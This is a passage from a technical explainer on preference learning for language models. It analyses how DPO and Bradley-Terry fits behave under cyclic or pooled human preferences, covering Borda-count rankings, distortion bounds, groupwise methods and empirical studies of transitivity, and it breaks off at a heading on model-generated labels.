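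The separation of the two terms matters more here than the rate. With d = 1,000 and h = 1, doubling both depth and width lowers the first term by only about half a percent, so the rate is a poor guide to how fast real language models improve. Some excess loss can remain even when the conditions for the lower bound don't hold. If there are finitely many responses, every pair is compared and no preference is certain, any violation of the triangle test leaves a positive excess, even if the scores are unbounded. But without the lower bound's conditions, the triangle-curl doesn't determine the size of that excess.

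Wills and colleagues propose the triangle-curl as a diagnostic but leave the estimator to future work, so developers do not yet have a ready way to measure it. Squaring noisy estimates would make preferences look more cyclic than they are. If 10 annotators vote on each pair of three equally good responses, chance alone gives a squared sum of about 1.2, compared with 4.3 for the true cycle. Developers could instead test for cycles directly, but *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that existing tests usually take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so they can detect a violation but cannot establish that preferences are transitive.

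### Why preference accuracy is not response quality

Wills and colleagues also connect the loss to accuracy. DPO implicitly predicts that annotators prefer the response with the higher implicit reward. They define contextual preference accuracy as the share of annotators' choices that DPO predicts correctly, with half credit for ties. They prove that this accuracy is below the best possible accuracy by at most the square root of twice the excess loss.

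In the cycle, loss and accuracy can rank the same scores differently. On pairs of different responses, a predictor that judges each pair separately is right 67% of the time. DPO's solution gives all the responses equal scores, so every pair is a tie and its accuracy is 50%. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority of annotators on two pairs and disagrees on the third, which gives it a higher accuracy of 56%. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B are equally accurate, and the annotators' choices give no reason to prefer any of the three.

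Even when preferences are consistent, a policy with high accuracy does not necessarily write good responses. An accurate policy has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy, but it may still be more likely to produce the worse one. Accuracy also doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference. A policy that multiplies the odds by only 1.001 in the right direction on every pair has the highest possible accuracy, but its output is almost the same as the reference policy's. Wills and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as one property of a policy, not as a measure of the quality of its text.

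### What the recorded pairs have to look like

The triangle test starts from preference probabilities, but a developer starts from a dataset of winners and losers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the Bradley-Terry condition for the dataset itself. Let P(x,y,y') be the probability that a random record contains prompt x, with y as the winner and y' as the loser. The records are consistent with Bradley-Terry exactly when there is a positive function h such that

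P(x,y,y') / P(x,y',y) = h(x,y) / h(x,y')

for every pair that annotators compare. The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y', so taking logarithms turns this into a reward difference with r = log h. Multiplying the ratios around a triangle gives 1, which is the triangle test again.

One way of collecting data guarantees this factorisation. Suppose that for each prompt, the winner comes from a distribution p₊ and the loser comes independently from another distribution p₋. Then P(x,y,y') is proportional to p₊(y|x) p₋(y'|x), and the condition holds with

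r(x,y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

Developers create such data when they pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's and label the strong model's answer as the winner. Suppose the strong model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Records in which A beats B are three times as common as the reverse, since 0.6 × 0.3 is three times 0.3 × 0.2. A's reward is log 3 and B's is 0.

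The optimal policy for this reward is proportional to π_ref (p₊/p₋)^(1/β). If the weak model is also the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy is exactly the strong model. With β = 0.1, training raises the ratio to the tenth power. The factor of 3 in favour of A then becomes about 59,000, and the policy produces A almost every time.

The data in this example fit Bradley-Terry perfectly even though no annotator judged them, so a good fit to synthetic pairs is not evidence that people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The fit is also guaranteed only if the pairs are unfiltered. If the developer keeps only the pairs in which a judge agrees that the strong model's answer is better, the winner and loser are no longer independent, and the factorisation can fail.

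In ordinary annotation, winners and losers are not independent even if Bradley-Terry holds. When an annotator picks the better of two samples from the same policy, if the loser is excellent, the winner probably is too. Pukdee and colleagues therefore prove a weaker converse, that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. The developer's dataset may come from a different distribution.

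Many pairs of distributions imply the same reward, but some need much more data than others. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items, a known reward and a small network, varying how often the losing responses were good. When the losers were nearly always bad or nearly always good, some responses were poorly connected by comparisons, and accuracy fell. High accuracy required both good connections and reward gaps large enough to detect.

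### What a misspecified fit recovers

Pukdee and colleagues prove that training on any dataset produces the same kind of fit that Gopalan and colleagues describe for limited policy networks, with each pair's KL divergence weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. When the factorisation fails, these weights matter even if the network is unlimited, because no reward fits all the pairs.

In the two-thirds cycle, the weights decide which response wins. Suppose 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs make up 10% each. The best-fitting rewards are 0.28 for A, 0 for C and −0.28 for B. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy is:

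| Most-compared pair | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (all equally often) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A and B | 94% | 0.3% | 6% |
| B and C | 6% | 94% | 0.3% |
| C and A | 0.3% | 6% | 94% |

Annotators have the same preferences in all four rows. When most comparisons are between A and B, the policy produces A 94% of the time, although two-thirds of annotators prefer C to A. If preferences followed Bradley-Terry, changing how often each pair is compared would affect only how much data the developer needed. When preferences form a cycle, whoever chooses the pairs can determine which of the three responses the policy produces most often.

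## Pooling people who disagree

In Condorcet's paradox, each group has a fixed ranking. But even if every annotator instead follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, each with their own rewards, their pooled choices generally do not follow it. A dataset pools these choices, usually without recording who made each one.

### Two groups

Suppose 70% of annotators give response A a reward 1 higher than B's, and the other 30% give B a reward 4 higher than A's. The share of comparisons that A wins is

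0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517

The average reward gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B is better on average even though A is preferred in 51.7% of comparisons. DPO fits a reward gap equal to the log-odds of 51.7%, which is 0.07 in favour of A. With β = 0.1, DPO doubles the odds of A against B, while the optimal policy for the average reward would divide them by about 148.

A would still win if the minority felt more strongly. Their votes for A add only half a percentage point to its win rate, so even if their gap were 400 instead of 4, A would win 51.2% of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a nearly identical example to show that the loss in average utility has no upper limit.

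The claim that B is better on average relies on the assumption that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences. The model assigns the minority a reward gap of 4 because they choose B 98% of the time. These annotators may care strongly, or they may just be more careful than the others. The results below mostly assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so that a unit of reward means the same for each person.

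Adding a third response shows that the pooled data violate Bradley-Terry. If the majority's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 4 and 8, annotators choose A over B 51.7% of the time and B over C equally often. From those rates, a single Bradley-Terry model would predict that they choose A over C 53.4% of the time, but they actually do so 61.7% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models.

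### Three groups and a cycle

Another link could fit those three percentages, but three groups can produce preferences that no increasing link fits. Suppose the groups are equally large:

| Group | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Groups 1 and 3 assign A a reward 4 higher than B's, and group 2 assigns B a reward 8 higher than A's, so A wins (2σ(4) + σ(−8))/3, or 65.5%, of comparisons with B. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. The cycle does not depend on extreme rewards, since dividing them all by 4 still leaves each majority at 52.7%.

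All three responses have an average reward of 4 here, so the right policy for the average reward is the reference policy, which DPO returns if annotators compare the pairs equally often. DPO gets this right only because the example is symmetric. If group 3 cared twice as much, with rewards of 8, 0 and 16, the averages would be 5.3, 4 and 6.7, and C would be clearly best. But the three majorities would change by less than one percentage point, so DPO would fit a reward gap of 0.008 between C and A, while the gap in average reward is 1.33.

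### What a single fitted reward recovers

With pooled data, the fitted reward ranks responses by how often they win. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating a random alternative:

Borda(y) = E[ p(y≻y'|x) ], with y' drawn from D

where D is the distribution that supplies the responses in the dataset. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss puts responses in the same order as their Borda counts. They assume unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs and a reward that can take any value for each response.

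Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for any D, provided that both responses in a pair come from it independently. As in the two-thirds cycle, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share at the minimum of the loss:

Borda(y) = E[ σ(r(y) − r(y')) ], with y' drawn from D

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher reward. In DPO, it also has a higher π/π_ref.

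Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count agrees with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The two can disagree when one response matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of them come from high-income families. These students slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

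No other method of fitting anonymous comparisons would solve this in general. The 51.7% in the two-group example could also come from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.07. The data would be identical, but A would be better in one population and B in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility for annotators who always choose the response they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous preference model.

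Borda count also tends to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who read summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count, though it wins only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. With β = 0.1, DPO would raise the medium summary's odds against the short one by only 14%, when it should divide them by 28. The main error is therefore that training hardly changes the policy. Whether a compromise is bad is partly a matter of values. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to pick a response that no group strongly opposes over one backed by a narrower majority.

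Siththaranjan and colleagues repeat another warning from voting theory, that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. An annotator who wants B to win can vote against B's strongest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other option.

### The choice of comparisons changes the ranking

Borda count depends on D, so changing which responses annotators see can change the ranking, even with unlimited data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups have these rewards:

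| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the first two responses are equally common in the data. DPO ranks the second response highest, as the average does, if the third makes up 2% of the data, but ranks the first highest if the third makes up 4%. The first two almost tie when compared directly, so their order depends on how often each beats the third. The first beats it 57% of the time and the second only 52%.

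To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treated the answer options as responses, and estimated each political group's rewards from its answers. Changing D could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the probability away from a uniform D was enough. They calculated the comparisons rather than collecting them, but the disagreements between the groups came from real survey answers.

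The Borda result requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently. It does not cover datasets that pair some responses more often than independent draws would, such as those from a leaderboard that keeps matching its top models. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, a 51.7% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats by a majority.

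### Why strong preferences count for less

Aouad and colleagues describe the same fit in terms of people instead of responses. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the response's features, so a vector of weights describes each person. If the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted vector is proportional to a weighted average of everyone's vectors. A person's influence on that average is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose one response over the other, so the people with the clearest preferences have the least influence. For example, a utility gap of 1 between two responses gives a variance of 0.20, while a gap of 4 gives 0.018.

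One proposed remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the logistic loss with one that counts only whether the fitted reward agrees with each choice. If individual reward gaps for every pair of responses are distributed symmetrically around the average gap, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward. A reward that agrees with every majority therefore ranks the responses correctly by that average. With linear utilities and sufficiently varied data, the estimator also recovers the direction of the average weight vector, but not its length.

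In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard fit. But in the 70/30 example the gaps are not symmetric and the majority favours A, which has the lower average, so the sign estimator would also rank A higher.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can get. They define the distortion of a training method as

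(highest average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the trained policy)

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that the method can lose two-thirds of the achievable utility.

In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and follows Bradley-Terry, choosing y over y' with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y'))). The constant κ, which is the same for everyone, measures how closely choices follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which here denotes the KL coefficient.) If people choose a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time, κ = log 99, or about 4.6. The bounds use the quantity

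D_κ = (κ/2) (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

which is 2.34 when κ = 4.6 and approaches κ/2 when κ is large.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on the policy | Distortion with a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D_κ²; at least about κ when κ is large | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Nash learning | D_κ | D_κ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D_κ | At least D_κ |

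Nash learning looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. RLHF and DPO have the same distortion because they reach the same policy in this setting.

The lower bound in the last row comes from populations that produce uninformative data. Suppose κ = 4.6 and 18.7% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The rest give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, but the special response has an average utility of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others. A method can't identify the special response from these comparisons, so when there are many responses, it almost always picks one whose average utility is 2.3 times lower. If the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the minority shrinks to keep every win rate at 50%, the ratio approaches D_κ.

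The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. A gap of 0.1 moves the choice probability 11 points away from one half, but a gap of 1 moves it only 49 points. The pooled percentages therefore understate what the minority would gain.

With several comparisons per person, a method could look for patterns within each person's choices. But the lower bound still applies to any method that seldom picks a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response. RLHF, DPO and Nash learning are all such methods.

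Nash learning matches the bound because of an inequality that holds for utilities between 0 and 1:

σ(κ(u − u')) − ½ ≤ κ(u/4 − ℓu'), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ

Let u be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and u' the utility of a response from the best allowed policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of the comparisons between the two, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average of u is therefore at least 4ℓ times the average of u', and 1/(4ℓ) is D_κ. For RLHF, the proof has to compare two responses through their records against other responses, and it uses the inequality twice. This gives D_κ², or 5.5 when κ = 4.6.

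### What the KL limit changes

A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF much worse, because it may rule out the response that RLHF gets right. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, and the numbers below fit their construction with κ = 4.6.

| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility for 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
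| Share of wins against c | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

Suppose 99% of the responses in the dataset are c, and a and b make up 0.5% each. Nearly all the evidence about a and b then comes from their comparisons with c, where b does slightly better than a because of its few devoted supporters. The fitted reward ranks b above a, although 70% of people would choose a over b.

This mistake is harmless if the policy can produce c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy divides its probability between a and b and almost never produces c. A KL limit of log 2 then allows any split between a and b but keeps c very rare. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b and gets about a fifth of the average utility it would have got from a. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct comparisons between a and b.

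If the developer can choose the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit even when κ is fixed, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. Gölz and colleagues also show that these results hold when the usual KL penalty replaces the KL limit, if the trained policy is compared only with policies no further from the reference than it is.

The exponential example needs a dataset whose responses differ greatly from those of the reference policy. That could happen when a developer trains on comparisons between other models' responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can perform this badly when the responses come from the reference policy itself.

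### Guarantees for each group

A policy with high average utility can still serve some people poorly. If the system has information about who is asking, it can use a different distribution over responses for different people. If there are two equally large groups and each values only its own favourite response, any policy that treats everyone the same gives an average utility of ½, while a policy that gives each group its favourite response raises the average to 1.

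*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method that achieves the distortion D_κ for every group at once, again with one comparison per person. The benchmark for each group is the best single policy for that group. The developer specifies the groups in advance, and the system needs each person's group memberships during training and use, for example from account settings.

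Separate Nash learning is enough when no one belongs to more than one group, but ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, each with little data. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) instead keeps one distribution over responses per group. For each person, it combines the distributions of their groups, then updates those distributions after the person's comparison. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups, but doubles when the smallest group is half as large.

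The factor D_κ cannot be improved when group membership is unrelated to preferences. For groups of like-minded people, Brodkey and colleagues prove a better bound. Let s be the average utility that members lose when they all get the group's best single policy instead of their own favourites. With enough data, GLHF falls short of that group policy by at most (D_κ − 1)s. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the loss approaches zero.

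In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. A second experiment used AI-generated ratings of six answers to one question. Both experiments had a short, fixed list of options, and GLHF has not been shown to work for a language model that has to generalise across prompts and write its own responses.

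### What to record about annotators

When one policy must serve everyone, the developer has to decide how to combine people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards fits the preference data equally well and doesn't change which policy has the highest average. But it would change the answer if the developer maximised the lowest group's reward, because the other group would then always be the lowest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, any rule that combines the groups' rewards for each response separately and is unaffected by such shifts must be a weighted sum.

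A method that trains the policy directly on comparisons can't find the optimum for the average reward from anonymous data, so Shirali and colleagues ask what else the developer could record. One option is to link two choices by the same person. Write Δ for an individual's reward gap and Δ̄ for the average. The pooled preference probability is then approximately

σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ)

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The correlation between each person's linked choices gives an estimate of the variance, and so of the second term. In a simulation with three groups, DPO favoured a compromise between the two outer groups, while the corrected version moved towards responses with a higher average reward.

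The correction is less reliable when people disagree as sharply as in the 70/30 example. There, the formula combined with the paper's variance estimate matches the observed 51.7% at three average gaps, 1.9, 0.1 and −2.0, but the true gap is −0.5. Because the three gaps differ in sign, the approximation is too crude here to show even which response is better.

A richer dataset gives an exact method. Suppose the groups are equally large and one person from each group judges every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that they all choose y rather than all choosing y' are

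exp( sum of the groups' reward gaps )

The log-odds among unanimous verdicts therefore equal the average reward gap times the number of groups. A developer can recover the optimal policy by training on these verdicts alone, using the DPO loss with the implicit reward gap multiplied by the number of groups.

Requiring unanimity discards every pair on which anyone disagrees. The 70/30 population can be treated as ten equal groups, seven preferring A by 1 and three preferring B by 4. The unanimous verdicts correctly favour B by 148 to 1, but only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous.

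Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that finds the optimal policy must ignore panels that disagree, if the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the trained and reference policies. A developer who wants to use all the data can fit a separate reward model for each group, relabel the pairs using the average reward, and run DPO. Training these reward models gives up the main convenience of DPO.

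The researchers tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on dialogue data with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium texts. The trained policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers resampled the simulated annotators for each pair until they agreed, so every pair had a label. With real annotators, the unanimous method would have had far less data than DPO.

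### Three-way choices

Sometimes nobody knows which groups exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether a developer can discover them from one choice per person. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·ψ(x,y), where the weights w vary between people.

With two-way choices the answer is no. If half of the population has weights w and the other half −w, the pooled probability for any pair is

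½ σ(z) + ½ σ(−z) = ½

where z is the first half's reward gap. Every choice of w gives the same data, and so does a population that is indifferent between all responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people or ties that a forced choice conceals.

Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the population gives the responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. Under Luce's rule, the second response gets 12% of the choices and the other two get 44% each. An indifferent population would choose each response a third of the time.

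Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 econometrics theorem showing that such choices, given infinitely many people, determine the whole distribution of weights. The features must vary enough, people's weights must be independent of the responses they see, and the distribution of weights must not have very heavy tails. The result also relies on the reward being linear, and whether it holds for more general rewards is an open question. Many two-way choices by the same person would also reveal that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

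The EM-DPO training method starts with several copies of the reference policy. It estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each hidden group, trains one policy per group with the annotators weighted by these probabilities, and repeats. The method handles two-way and three-way choices. Its result can depend on the starting point.

The test used simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each person made a single choice. The table shows how accurately the best available policy predicted each personality's preferences.

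| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate DPO policies, known groups | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the policies for known groups remained. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people, and one choice gives little evidence of which group a person belongs to. The policies for known groups also had more data.

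If the system can't tell which group a user belongs to, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one that limits the worst group's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Regret is the difference between two rewards for the same group, so adding a constant to all of that group's rewards does not change it. The objection to maximising the lowest reward therefore does not apply. In a test based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the worst group's regret was 1.73 with the combined policy and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. Regret still depends on the scale of each group's rewards, so a group whose members choose more consistently has more influence on the result.

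## How far real preference data depart from the model

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cycles, and it generally cannot represent the pooled preferences of people with different rewards. How much these limits matter in practice depends on how far real choices depart from the model. Researchers have measured the departure for individuals who choose repeatedly, for votes pooled over many people, and for language models, which developers often use in place of people to label data.

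### Cycles in labels and cycles in probabilities

A cycle in a few recorded choices may be due to chance, so it does not show that the underlying probabilities form a cycle. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of inconsistency. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who compares objects numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the larger number in every pair but one. Their choices contain one cycle if the exception is that they prefer 0 to 2, but 100 cycles if it is that they prefer 0 to 101.

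Establishing that preferences have no cycle takes many votes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* presents a test whose null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails. If annotators choose A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each, the test needs about 105 votes on each pair to conclude, at the 5% level, that weak transitivity holds, but preference datasets usually have only one vote per pair.

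### One person choosing repeatedly

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce cycles in people's preferences. The first offered $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble raised the probability by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Each gamble was shown on a card, with the prize as a number but the probability only as a black sector of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles and take the safer one.

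Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a short first session and kept the eight whose choices showed this pattern. Each then judged every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them.

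Tversky selected both the gambles and the students, so the experiment shows that stable cycles can occur but not how common they are. Of 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern in a short session with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in probability between gambles were twice as large.

Annotators could also have cyclic preferences. Suppose three answers contain two, one and no factual errors, and the more accurate answers are longer. An annotator might ignore a difference of one error and pick the shorter answer, but pick the more accurate answer when the difference is two. This annotator would prefer the two-error answer to the one-error answer, the one-error answer to the error-free answer, and the error-free answer to the two-error answer.

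A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices of the student above would give the gambles nearly equal rewards, because each gamble wins between 46% and 54% of its comparisons overall. The model therefore predicts no split wider than 56 to 44.

Regenwetter and colleagues dispute that such data show intransitive preferences. In their example, a dissertation adviser who teaches in three buildings chooses between pairs of meeting places, always picking the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. Her choices form exactly the two-thirds cycle. Her ranking is consistent on any given day but changes with the building, and the three rankings are those of Condorcet's paradox.

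Their mixture model allows any such variation, provided that each choice follows some ranking. It still restricts the probabilities:

p(A≻B) + p(B≻C) − p(A≻C) ≤ 1

If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both rankings hold together at least 80% of the time, so A must rank above C at least that often. Choosing A over C only 70% of the time would break this rule. The rule allows the two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time each, because A then has to be chosen over C at least one-third of the time, and it is chosen exactly that often.

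For the student in Tversky's experiment, the left-hand side reaches 1.15 for some sets of three gambles. With 20 choices per pair, that is only about one standard error above the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations at about the 5% rate expected by chance.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that this analysis assumes that a new ranking is drawn at random for each choice. *Risky decision making* lists three later studies that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find many individuals who violate weak transitivity in the predicted way.

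The dispute over the adviser's rationality doesn't matter for DPO, because the loss depends on choice probabilities. No increasing link fits the two-thirds cycle, whether the chooser has cyclic preferences or a ranking that changes from day to day. The mixture model can therefore explain choices by one person that a single reward cannot. The table shows which conditions each of four sets of probabilities satisfies.

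| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67%, 67%, 33% | No | Yes | No | No |
| 90%, 90%, 70% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 60%, 60%, 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 73%, 73%, 88% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Failing any of these tests rules out Bradley-Terry, but passing one of the first three is weak evidence for it.

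### Votes pooled over many people

Whether a reward model is affected by a preference cycle also depends on which responses it represents differently. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes the reward from those numbers, so two responses with the same representation get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this fact in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to split the excess loss into two parts.

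Let p be the pooled preference probability for a pair of responses, p̃ the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the network, and p_r the probability that the reward implies. The excess loss is exactly

E[ KL( p ‖ p̃ ) ] + E[ KL( p̃ ‖ p_r ) ]

The first term is the information lost when the representation treats different responses alike. The second is the disagreement that the reward fails to fit among responses the representation distinguishes. If the representation distinguishes all responses, the first term is zero and the second is the excess loss that Wills and colleagues bound with the triangle-curl.

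The split is easy to calculate for two examples from earlier sections, with three equally common responses and the best possible scores:

| Preferences | Responses that look alike | Information lost | Disagreement no score can fit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds cycle | All three | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| | A and C | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| | None | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 60%, 60%, 95% | All three | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |
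| | A and B | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| | None | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

A richer representation shifts loss from the first term to the second because it no longer averages votes on responses that the network couldn't previously tell apart. In the cycle, B loses to A two-thirds of the time and beats C two-thirds of the time. If the network can't distinguish A from C, these results average to an even split, which equal scores fit perfectly. Once it can, it has to fit each result separately, and no set of scores fits the whole cycle.

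Dong and colleagues prove that the first term is at least twice the average squared difference between p and p̃. This difference can only shrink as the representation becomes finer. Their lower bound on the second term depends on how frequent and strong the cycles are among the averaged probabilities. For the two-thirds cycle with all responses distinct, this bound is 0.012, compared with an actual loss of 0.038. The DPO version of their theorem uses a factor of eight instead of two in the first bound, which is too large. If all three responses in the cycle look alike, a factor of eight would require a loss of at least 0.148, but the actual loss is 0.038.

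The split does not imply their conclusion that a representation of intermediate size may be best. If a finer representation keeps the distinctions made by a coarse one, a network can use it to compute any reward it could compute from the coarse one. With full optimisation, the finer representation therefore either lowers the minimum total loss or leaves it unchanged, as in the table.

Their experiments used three datasets of human judgements:

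- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, from which the researchers constructed comparisons.
- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, which the researchers converted to pairwise win rates.
- MT-Bench contains people's choices between chatbot responses in multi-turn conversations.

The researchers represented each item with a pretrained sentence encoder and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, the first term fell and the second rose as the number of dimensions grew, for both reward models and DPO. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Adding distinctions cannot raise the best achievable total, so the increase beyond that point must have another cause, such as incomplete optimisation. In the DPO tests, the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over items that looked alike, so they did not refit the scores to each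 representation.

In Jester and Sushi, each person's comparisons are transitive because they are derived from that person's ratings or ranking, so any cycle in these datasets must come from pooling different people's comparisons. MT-Bench is closest to the data that developers use for DPO, but a rising second term there doesn't measure how common cycles are, because the term also rises when the link function is wrong, or by chance when only a few people voted on a pair.

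Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for distinct groups in pooled votes. Their human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and share of random choices. In the largest component, with 59% of the weight, the scores favored sparing children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they favored sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third component had the remaining 15%.

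A single ranking would hide disagreement among people. But the exact components a model identifies depend on its assumptions, because anonymous votes between two responses generally cannot show whether a split comes from opposed groups or from indifferent people.

### Labels from language models

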